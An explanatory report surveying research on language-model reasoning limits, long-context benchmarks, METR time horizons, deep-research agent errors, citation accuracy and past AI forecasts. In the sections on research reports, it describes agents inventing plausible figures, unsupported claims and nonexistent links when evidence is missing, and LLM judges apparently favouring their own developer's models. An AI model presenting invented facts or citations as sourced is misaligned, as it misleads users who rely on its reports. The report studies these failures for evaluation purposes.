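Models can fail to recall even a single fact when the question reverses the order in which they learned it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They then gave the models the description and asked for the name. As *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) summarises the result, the models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. Across a large set of real celebrities and their parents, GPT-4 correctly answered 79% of questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" but only 33% of the reverse questions, like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?"

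The cause seems to be how developers train the models. Learning to predict a description from a name doesn't teach a model to predict the name from the description. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on one reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text both forwards and backwards, leaving names intact, and got far better results on reversed questions. They argue that more ordinary text won't solve the problem, because most facts are rare even on the whole internet and may appear in only one direction.

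The reversal curse affects facts a model recalls from training. A model that learned "orvatine blocks Q7" might fail to name orvatine when asked which drug blocks Q7. If the approval document containing that sentence is in its context window, the model can use the fact in either direction.

### Two hops without writing

Early tests of two-hop reasoning without written intermediate steps were hard to interpret, because a model that answers "Yoko Ono" may have seen her name near the song's title many times. In 2024, researchers who looked inside models found substantial evidence of the first hop but only moderate evidence of the second. Larger models were better only at the first hop.

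Balesni and colleagues excluded such shortcuts by inventing 693 pairs of facts, each giving a person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained four models, including GPT-4o, on both facts from every pair, reworded 30 times. For 450 of the pairs, they also trained the models on the two-hop question and its answer, to teach them the task. They then tested the models on the two-hop questions for the other 243 pairs.

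The models knew the separate facts and did well on the test when they could write out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. The researchers then forced one model to store the first kind of fact in earlier layers than the second. It still failed, so the order of storage can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suspect that a model learns "Hay" in one form as something to write and in another as something to look up, and that writing the name down turns the first form into the second.

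Two changes to the test gave better results. Models could sometimes answer without written steps if both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt, or if only the first fact was invented. For example, Balesni and colleagues trained a model on the favourite programming languages of fictional people, then asked who had created the language that one of them liked. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model got about 20% of the two-hop questions right. It could recall over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it correctly answered roughly a third of the questions for which it could recall both facts.

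*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar pattern. Models joined facts reliably when the second one was within the range of their training, but failed when it wasn't, even though they knew both facts. This is a problem for a drug company, because the connections worth discovering are those nobody has written about. The paper suggests building models that send text through the same layers repeatedly, so that the result of one lookup is in the right form for the next.

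Language models' ability to combine real facts varies with the type of fact. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues asked models questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. They excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models could combine about 80% of the pairs of facts they knew when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year, as in the Johansson question.

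Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested newer models in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts* (2026). He asked them, for example, which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death (86, so the answer is radon).

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 10% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 31% | 7% |
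| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 60% | 34% |

Greenblatt got the scores for the two newer models by putting the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. The numbers give the model more tokens to process before it answers, but no information. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro got 46% of the two-hop questions right. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

Unwritten reasoning has therefore improved a lot since 2023, and models newer than Gemini 3 Pro may do better still. But a model that can write down its steps rarely needs to reason without doing so. For a machine that answers from a knowledge store, the main consequence of weak unwritten reasoning is that it can't be expected to notice a connection between two papers it saw in training unless a question or a search brings up one of them. Hidden steps are also harder for a user to check than written ones, although written steps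 don't always show how the model reached its answer.

### Questions about a whole document

Some questions can't be answered from one or two passages. A company might want to know whether complaints about a product became more common after March. To find out, a model has to classify every customer message, check its date, and count the complaints from before and after March.

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of such questions. In one half, the model reads thousands of short texts, each with a date and a user's name, and must say which category is most common or how the mix of categories changed over time. The other half uses transcripts of a *Dungeons & Dragons* show whose fans had counted every dice roll and spell by hand. Each item is easy to judge on its own, but most models scored below 50% when the input was 128,000 tokens long.

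Counting was harder than classifying, since scores rose by only 1 to 11 points when the researchers supplied the category of every text. On the show's transcripts, GPT-5 scored 16 to 18 points lower as a simple agent that could search by keyword and run code than when it read everything directly.

Some models also left many questions unanswered. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro used its whole allowance on reasoning in 64% of cases. GPT-5.2 did very well on MRCR, the test of finding one poem among several similar ones, but attempted only 32% of Oolong's counting questions at that length and got about half of those right. The older GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 45% of those right, so it answered about twice as many correctly.

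Newer models do better, especially when they can write programs. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model older than GPT-6 Astra, on 50 of Oolong's counting questions. The model scored 64% when it read the text directly. It scored 86%, at less than a third of the cost, when it used mini-swe-agent, a program that lets a model work with files and run scripts.

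The team also wrote four harder tasks, for which an answer counts only if it is completely right. The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's results when it read the text directly and when it used the best of four control programs for each task.

| Task | Reading directly | Best control program |
|---|---|---|
| Find the 5 people out of 160 who meet every condition | 58% | 56% |
| Find the 15 memos out of 700 that contradict others | 44% | 100% |
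| Follow an eight-step calculation through 320 records | 94% | 96% |
| Find the 5 pairs among 200 programs that do the same thing | 44% | 52% |

The memo task tests cross-referencing. In one memo, Ms. Lee teaches Algebra 101; in another, she is in class on Monday at 9 a.m.; in a third, the algebra teacher is in class on Friday at 2 p.m. None looks wrong by itself. An agent that searched by embeddings solved only 6% of these tasks because it kept finding related memos without checking every claim. With mini-swe-agent, the model collected the facts into a table, wrote a script to combine them, and solved every task for about 58 cents each.

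This is close to what Japan's Fifth Generation project and Cyc planned, which was a program that draws conclusions from formal statements. Those projects had to pay people to write the statements, whereas here the language model wrote them. But the researchers generated the memos for the test, so the memos are much tidier than real scientific literature. A script that doesn't recognize Q7 and scarrin as the same protein will miss the connection, as a Prolog program would.

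No control program was best on every task. Mini-swe-agent had the highest average, 68%, but on the task with 160 people it lowered the score from 58% to 42%. The people had to meet conditions such as "enjoys fruit". One document might mention a fondness for watermelon, which counts, and another a watermelon-scented candle, which does not.

Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, isolated one reason such tasks are hard. In a list of about 128,000 tokens, they hid one run of words that met certain conditions. One version of the task asked for any such run, and the other asked for all of them. The right answer was the same, but most models did much worse on the second version because they had to make sure there were no other runs. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception and did much better. The models were usually limited to 16,000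 tokens of output, so part of the drop may come from running out of room. A researcher who asks for every drug that acts on a protein, or needs to know that there is none, is asking the harder kind of question.

### How errors multiply

If each step in a chain has the same chance *p* of being right, and errors are independent, all *n* steps will be right with probability *pⁿ*. A ten-step chain with 95% accuracy per step has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of being right at every step.

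| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

A small difference in reliability at each step becomes very large over a long chain. In Pham and colleagues' eight-step task, the model needs each result to know what to look up next, so one wrong match sends it to the wrong records from then on. When reading directly, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 94% of the chains and GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, completed 38%. If errors were independent, GPT-5.6 Sol would have got about 99% of single steps right and GLM-5.3 about 89%, so a test of single steps alone might make the two models seem nearly equal.

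The formula assumes that an error is final, but a model can check its work. Suppose that it gets each step right 95% of the time, notices four out of five of its errors and then tries the step once more. Its success rate per step becomes

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988

and its chance of getting through ten steps rises from 60% to 89%. A model can also backtrack, which means going back to an earlier step when a later one fails. If a search for "scarrin" finds nothing, for example, the agent can return to the protein database and try another name.

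This works best with errors that are easy to notice, such as an empty search result or a script that crashes, and works badly when the check relies on the same mistake as the original step. For example, a model that mistakenly treats Q7 and scarrin as different proteins can review its answer ten times and miss the error each time.

Shared causes of error can also make a long chain more reliable than the formula implies. Suppose a model completely misunderstands 5% of questions and makes no other errors. Each step is then right 95% of the time, and a ten-step chain is also right 95% of the time, because the errors all fall on the same questions.

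### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, measures how reliability falls as tasks get longer. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. An agent with a one-hour horizon may need only five minutes for a task that takes an expert an hour.

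To estimate a model's time horizon, METR first times people on a set of tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the human times at which the curve crosses those success rates.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. METR's paper attributes the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. By May 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, the limit of what its tasks could reliably measure.

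The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the way success falls with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive material, and the 50% horizon *T* is its half-life:

chance of success on a task of length *t* = 0.5^(t/T)

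An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Setting the formula equal to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives an 80% horizon of T × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322 × T. This is about a third of T because three periods with an 80% chance of success have a combined chance of 0.8³, or about 51%. If the 50% horizon is one hour, the predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes and the predicted 99% horizon is 52 seconds.

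### Does the failure rate stay constant?

METR publishes both horizons, so anyone can test the prediction. The figures below come from its original set of tasks.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon Ord's model predicts | 80% horizon METR published | Ratio of the published horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 52 min | 32 min | 0.20 |
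| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

The prediction is fairly good for the oldest model and bad for the newest. Opus 4.5 could do much longer tasks than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 50% reliability, but slightly shorter ones at 80%. Part of this may be noise, since METR's range for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. At the bottom of that range, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon would be 0.25, the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

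Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second number, *k*:

chance of success = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

If *k* is 1, this is the old model. If *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values of about 0.6 for AI agents, with little change from older models to newer ones. At 0.6, the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon multiplied by 0.322^(1/0.6), or 0.15. For Opus 4.5 that gives 44 minutes, which is closer but still too long. Ord says he is puzzled by the remaining gap.

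A falling failure rate doesn't prove that agents recover from their mistakes. Ord pointed out in 2025 that some tasks may be easier per minute than others. The hard ones would then cause most of the early failures, leaving mostly easier tasks, so the average rate would fall even if the rate for each task were constant.

Humans have an even lower *k*, about 0.37, so on very long tasks they do better than an agent with the same 50% horizon, and on very short ones they do worse. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks and still on more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. A constant failure rate would give 0.4% at 12 hours. Ord's 2025 paper gives 6.25%, but that is the figure for 6 hours, so the contrast is stronger than he claimed. This may be because humans are better at correcting mistakes, but the data also mix people of different ability, which would produce the same effect.

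The 99% horizon matters most to anyone who wants to rely on an agent without checking its work, but nobody knows how long it is. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long.

The 80% horizon may also be unreliable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the AI systems as tasks taking 30. If a model succeeds about 80% of the time throughout that range, a tiny change in its results could move its 80% horizon from 30 minutes to 2. Fithian also concluded that increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

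METR's original tasks were mostly software tasks that a computer could mark. Developers can train models very effectively on such tasks, and an agent can try again when its program fails the tests. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's results exaggerate what agents can do at work. He concludes from OpenAI's data on its staff's use of AI that the 80% horizon on real research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

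METR tried to cover more kinds of work in a new set of results published in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tasks include much longer ones and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Progress on some abilities was still exponential. But when models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding which of two conflicting kidney studies to believe is more like scoring an argument than fixing a program.

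## Reconciling many sources: research reports and literature reviews

A doctor who wants to know whether scarrin matters in kidney disease needs a report that weighs the two conflicting studies and gives a source for each claim. Research agents write such reports quickly. In *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, five agents averaged between 4 and 30 minutes per report.

### From question to report

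Many research agents divide the work among several language models, or several copies of one, each with its own instructions. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes three open-source systems of this kind. In each, searchers run web queries and condense the results, researchers turn these into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report.

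For the scarrin question, the system would start with a plan, such as to find every study that measured the protein in patients and explain any disagreement. It would then search, read and search again. Its notes might include these:

```
2024 paper:           scarrin raised in patients with scarred kidneys
2025 paper:           scarrin normal in kidney patients
2025 paper, methods:  all patients at an early stage
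```

The third note could resolve the conflict, since scarrin may rise only as the disease advances. But a searcher that condenses the 2025 paper to one sentence will probably leave out the stage of the disease, which looks like a minor detail until somebody compares the two papers. The orchestrator then has two contradictory findings and can't explain them without reopening the paper. Hirsch and colleagues compare this process to a game of telephone.

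Finally, the orchestrator writes the report and attaches a citation to each claim. It often has to do this from notes about pages it has not read.

### Where the errors enter

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) classifies agents' errors using complete records of their work. Some were technical, such as a blocked page or a web address typed into a search engine. These mattered less than one might expect, because agents usually try another page when one won't load. One small agent made technical errors in 72% of its steps on GAIA, a set of multi-step questions, and still got 63% of the answers right. On BrowseComp, it made them in only 25% of its steps but got 17% of the answers right.

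Poor search decisions caused more problems. On 100 BrowseComp questions, an agent based on GPT-5-mini wrote poor queries in 41 cases, gave up too early in 20, and in another 20 relied on the short extracts in the search results without opening the pages. Agents can also ignore the right evidence after finding it.

To test full reports, Yu and colleagues gave two agents 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, a widely used set of research questions. The table shows how many of the 100 reports had each kind of error. A report can have more than one kind.

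| Error | Open Deep Research | Step Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Neglects a contradiction or leans too heavily on one source | 10 | 23 |
| Makes claims that the retrieved sources don't support | 25 | 80 |
| Drifts away from the question or the instructions | 51 | 7 |
| No error of these kinds | 44 | 13 |

An agent typically invents a claim when it hasn't found something the report needs. If the user asked for a table of scarrin levels at each stage of the disease and no study covers the middle stage, the agent may fill in a plausible number. Yu and colleagues suggest that neglected contradictions and unsupported claims form a dangerous combination in Step Deep Research, but the two appear linked only in Open Deep Research. There, 9 out of 10 reports with a neglected contradiction also had unsupported claims, compared with 25% of all reports. In Step Deep Research, the rates were nearly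 the same, at 78% (18 of 23) for reports with a neglected contradiction and 80% for all reports.

The counts of neglected contradictions are probably too low. GPT-5 judged all the reports, and it could count a neglected contradiction only if it detected that contradiction itself in a long record. GPT-5 also powers Open Deep Research, so it may miss the same contradictions that agent missed.

Hirsch and colleagues traced errors to the part of each system that made them. They checked up to 200 sentences from each part against the material that part had received, and counted both false claims and missing citations as errors. In MS-Agent, the searchers summarised one document at a time using OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano model, and only 0.9% of their sentences had errors. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the searchers summarised all the documents from a query together, and 62% of their sentences had errors. The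 two systems use different models, but the gap is large enough to suggest that combining documents is much harder than condensing one.

In AI-Q's final reports, 85% of the errors came from the orchestrator. About three in ten of these were claims that its notes didn't support, and the rest were faulty citations. The researchers then told the orchestrator not to use uncited notes and gave it excerpts from the sources in place of the notes. Citations improved by about five percentage points. The model that judged the sentences also makes errors, and it agreed with human annotators on 38 of 50.

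### Missing sources and unsupported claims

Suppose the report states that scarrin levels double in late-stage patients. If it cites a web page that never existed, the doctor will find out when she clicks the link. But if it cites the real 2024 paper, which says that levels are raised but not by how much, she has to read the paper to discover the problem. A claim can also match its source and be false because the source is wrong. *DREAM* (2026), another paper on evaluating research agents, therefore treats factual correctness as separate from citation support.

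Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether cited web addresses exist. They classed a dead link as stale if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had any copy of the page, and as invented if it had none. Across ten models and agents from 2024 and 2025, between 3% and 13% of links were invented.

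Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rate of invented links. It cited 113 links per report, of which about 15 were typically invented. OpenAI's agent cited 41 links per report and invented one or two. Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, but a real page that the archive never saved would count as invented and inflate the figures.

The failure rate also varied by field. In a separate test with questions from 32 academic and professional fields, 4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed in mathematics and 17% in medicine.

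This problem is largely fixable, because a program can test a link without understanding the page. When Rao and colleagues let three models check their links while answering, the share of links confirmed dead fell below 1%. But checking only helps if the model acts on the result, and a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the checker had already rejected.

Checking whether a cited page supports a claim is harder, because a person or a model has to read the page. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, used language models to judge the citations that 14 models produced on 130 research questions. The table shows five of the 14 models.

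| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |

Almost all the links worked and most led to relevant pages, but the pages supported only about half to three quarters of the claims. The newer Claude and GPT models did worse than the ones they replaced, so better models don't necessarily cite more accurately.

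More searching also made citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool use from 2 calls to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. On BrowseComp, however, extra searching raises accuracy, perhaps because an agent looking for one fact can discard everything else once it finds it, while an agent writing a report has to keep track of which of a hundred pages each claim came from.

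The percentages probably understate how many claims have support. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the test applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, though it may belong only to the last one. The test also counts uncertain judgments as failures. If longer searches lead to longer passages, these rules could also explain part of the decline with more searching. Even so, a doctor who finds a working link to a relevant paper can't assume that the paper supports the report's claim.

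### Combining figures from several sources

Some tasks require calculations with data from different sources. *A Benchmark for Deep Information Synthesis* (Paul, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeepSynth, a set of 120 such tasks covering 67 countries. One question, which a travel agency in Singapore might ask, is which countries outside ASEAN (the Association of Southeast Asian Nations) sent Singapore at least 95% as many visitors in 2023 as in 2019, and whether those visitors came for business or tourism. An agent has to identify ASEAN's members, get the arrivals for both years, compare them country by country and look up the reasons for travel.

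Sixteen experts wrote the tasks, spending about five and a half hours on each. The team kept a task only if a second person independently reached the same answer. People can therefore solve the tasks, but the paper doesn't compare their success rate with the agents'.

Each answer is a list of labelled values, and the main score combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the right answer has ten values and an agent gives eight, of which five are right. Its precision is 5/8, its recall is 5/10, and its F1 score is 0.56, or 56 on the paper's 0-to-100 scale.

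OpenAI's o3-deep-research scored highest, with 9 out of 100, and got 3 of the 120 tasks completely right. GPT-5.2 Pro scored almost as high without searching the web. The agents with web access used models from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

Paul and colleagues examined 32 failures by OWL, an open-source agent running on GPT-4.1. In 15 cases the agent didn't reach the right source, and in 16 it had the right information but drew the wrong conclusion (a few cases involved both). Planning was part of the difficulty. When the researchers gave another agent the list of steps, but not their results, its score rose from 4 to 10.5.

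The results also varied a lot between attempts, as with the erratic machine described in the first section. In a smaller test with 40 tasks, an agent that tried each task five times got about a quarter of them right at least once, but its most common answer was right for only 5% of the tasks. Running the agent again therefore helps only a user who can recognise the right answer.

### Grading a whole report

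DeepSynth can use a formula for scoring because its answers are lists of values. A report has no single right wording, so graders need a checklist. The 100 tasks in DRACO are based on requests from Perplexity users who were unhappy with the answers they got. Perplexity chose these from tens of millions of requests, so research agents are clearly in ordinary use. One task is to compare industrial mega-farms in Ukraine, Brazil, China, and Saudi Arabia's holdings in the United States, along with the local resistance to them.

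Twenty-six domain experts helped write the checklists, which have about 39 items each. Half the items are facts the report should state correctly. Each item has a weight, and errors to avoid have negative weights. A report's score is the sum of the weights of the items it meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights, with a minimum of zero. For example, a checklist might give 10 points for the right dose, 5 for citing the drug's label and −50 for harmful advice. A report that does all three gets (10 + 5 − 50) / 15, which is below zero, so it scores 0. In the actual checklists, the most dangerous medical recommendations have a weight of −500.

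| System | Facts | Citations | Presentation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity with Claude Opus 4.6 | 68% | 65% | 90% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with web search | 58% | 56% | 74% | 60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 55% | 52% | 87% | 59% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 51% | 46% | 63% | 52% |

Every system did better on presentation than on facts, so readers may trust the reports more than they should. The citation score mainly measures whether a report cites the right original documents, not whether those documents support its claims.

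Perplexity's product came first on the company's own benchmark. The choice of tasks worked against the product, because they came from requests it had handled badly and the team sent back for revision any task on which it scored above 90%. An independent test would still be better evidence.

A language model judges whether a report meets each item, and the scores depend heavily on which model is used. The winning system scored 50% with GPT-5.2 as the judge, 71% with Gemini 3 Pro and 76% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The top four systems stayed in the same order, but two lower ones swapped places. Judges may also favour their own developer's models. Sonnet 4.5 scored the four systems that used Claude 25 to 27 percentage points higher than GPT-5.2 did, but scored the two from OpenAI only 16 to 18 points higher.

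Later scores have the same problem. Steel.dev's *DRACO* (2026), a leaderboard that collects results from several companies, lists 80% for Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's evaluation and 59% in OpenRouter's, which used a different judge. Results from one judge are easier to compare. With Claude Opus 4.6 judging, Anthropic reported 78% for Opus 4.7 and 86% for Claude Mythos 5, so reports seem to be improving, at least by that judge's standards.

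Another approach is to ask which of two reports is better. The automated grader in *CompareDR* (2026) agreed with people on 69 of 80 such choices, or 86%, which makes it a fairly good substitute for asking people. But people can prefer the clearer of two reports even if it has a wrong figure, especially if they don't check the sources.

### Surveying a scientific literature

Scientists write literature reviews to find the important papers on a subject and show how they relate. In *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) collected 72 highly cited reviews about language models, each with a diagram that sorts its papers into a tree of categories. They gave agents only the topic, then compared the papers the agents found and the categories they created with the experts'.

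The best agent, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the papers the experts had cited, or about 11 out of 53 per review. Only 29% of the papers it listed were on the experts' lists. In a later test with newer agents, the best found 25%, but the agents did this mainly by listing more papers. The agents did badly even though in nearly a quarter of the runs they found the review whose list they were supposed to reproduce.

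These figures would mean more with a human comparison. Two experts writing about the same topic wouldn't cite the same 53 papers, and nobody measured how many of one expert's papers another would find. If a second expert found 50% of them, the agents' 21% would look much less bad than it does against 100%.

Zhang and colleagues compared language models with people at organising papers. They gave the models the experts' exact list of papers to sort. The experts' category trees averaged 4.9 levels deep, and the models' only 3 to 3.6. When pushed to go deeper, the models split the papers into fragments instead of finding better categories. Two people did the same task for ten of the reviews, and in all ten their trees were closer to the experts' than the models' were, by an average of 13 percentage points after adjusting for depth.

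The result was reversed on a simpler measure, the adjusted Rand index, which compares which papers two people or models have put in the same group. It is 100% if the groups are identical and about zero if they match only by chance. The models' groups scored 36% against the experts', while the two people's groups scored only 23% against each other. Competent people evidently sort the same papers in different ways, so a low score doesn't prove that a model's grouping is bad. The models' weakness was arranging the groups under broader ideas.

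AstaBench, built by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), covers more of a scientist's work. Its more than 2,400 problems test understanding the literature, writing code, analysing data and carrying out a research project from start to finish. According to Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026), the top score rose from about 53% in August 2025 to 58% in April 2026, when Claude Opus 4.7 came first. The best scores improved a lot in coding and complete projects, but only moderately in understanding the literature.

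In the hardest project tasks, an agent has to turn a research idea into working code and a written report. In the 2025 results, the best agent often completed 60% to 70% of the steps but finished only 3% of the tasks without a mistake. Compounding errors could explain a gap this large, since an agent with a 70% chance of success on each of ten independent steps would complete all ten about 3% of the time. Opus 4.7 scored ten points higher on complete projects than the model before it, but a Claude model judged the results.

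### What happened when experts checked

*Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes tests by the research organisation FutureHouse of PaperQA2, an agent that searches papers, summarises relevant passages and answers questions from the summaries. In one test, the agent took claims from biology papers and searched for other papers that contradicted them. It found an average of 2.3 contradictions per paper. Human experts confirmed 70% of them, and the rest were false alarms. An agent can therefore find many real contradictions when it looks for them, which suggests that agents neglect them in reports partly because nobody has made finding them a separate step. However, the figures don't measure how many contradictions the agent missed.

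OpenScholar, from researchers at the University of Washington and Ai2, answers questions from a store of 45 million open-access papers. It writes a draft, criticises it, searches again to fill the gaps and then checks the citations. *Synthesizing scientific literature with retrieval-augmented language models* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few direct comparisons with people, in which scientists compared OpenScholar's answers with those written by other experts. They preferred OpenScholar's 51% of the time when it used a small model and 70% when it used GPT-4o. They preferred the answers of GPT-4o without OpenScholar only 32% of the time, so most of the improvement came from the search and the checking. But OpenScholar's answers were also more comprehensive than the experts', and the scientists may have preferred them for that without checking each claim.

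Kosmos, from Edison Scientific, which grew out of FutureHouse, goes further and draws its own conclusions. It works on one research goal for up to 12 hours, reading about 1,500 papers and analysing the user's data. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (*Kosmos*, 2025) had independent scientists check 102 statements from three of its reports.

| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| From data analysis | 86% |
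| From the literature | 82% |
| Combining and interpreting results | 58% |
| All statements | 79% |

Kosmos was least accurate at inference, the step that makes such a system worth having. About 58% of its interpretations were correct, though with only 102 statements evaluated, that figure could easily be off by ten or more points. At that rate, a scientist who accepted all of Kosmos's interpretations would be wrong about two times in five, and the other statements in the report wouldn't help her identify which ones were wrong.

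### Answers about the news

News is a hard test of cross-referencing because articles go out of date within days and many outlets repeat the same original story. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, describes a test by 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. Journalists put questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025 and graded about 3,000 answers in 14 languages.

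Forty-five percent of the assistants' answers had at least one significant problem. In 31% of answers, the problem was with sources, such as a missing citation or one that didn't support the claim, and 20% had major errors of fact. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly with sourcing. Some assistants still named Francis as the pope weeks after his death. At that point, the web had years of pages calling him the pope and only a few weeks of pages that didn't, so an assistant that followed the majority would get it wrong.

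The share of answers about BBC news with significant problems fell from 51% in the BBC's first test, published in February 2025, to 37% in this study. Newer models have probably reduced it further. The study doesn't show how often a journalist answering the same questions in a few seconds would make such errors. But a journalist who wasn't sure could say so, while the assistants declined to answer only about 0.5% of the questions.

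## How numerical forecasts have fared

In 2016 researchers asked AI experts how many years it would take machines to answer questions from the web better than a person could. Forecasts that specific are rare. Most give dates for human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do more or less any mental work a person can.

### The twenty-year forecast

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 such dates from predictions made since 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, or the year to which a forecaster had given a 50% chance.

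The predicted dates were often fifty years apart, but many predictions put human-level AI a similar number of years ahead. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 21 put it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. One cynical explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but far enough away that the researcher will have retired before the prediction can be proved wrong. Another is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for this second explanation, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy.

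Repeating "twenty years" isn't necessarily a mistake, though. Suppose a researcher thinks the necessary breakthrough has a 3.4% chance of happening each year, however many years have already passed without one. Her median forecast will always be twenty years away, because 0.966 to the power of 20 is about 0.5. Even if her estimate is right, there is about a one in eight chance that sixty years will pass without a breakthrough.

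Armstrong and Sotala also reported that 15 predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern of waits between the prediction and the predicted date as the rest. This is weak evidence that the rest will fail too, because the failed group was bound to contain short waits. A prediction made in 1990, for example, could be in that group only if it gave a date before 2012.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts' predictions looked just like everybody else's, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether the predictor was an expert. The column they had used seems to have recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority instead of a model or an argument, so the inventor Ray Kurzweil appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with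 the same title, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the mistake only because the data were public.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

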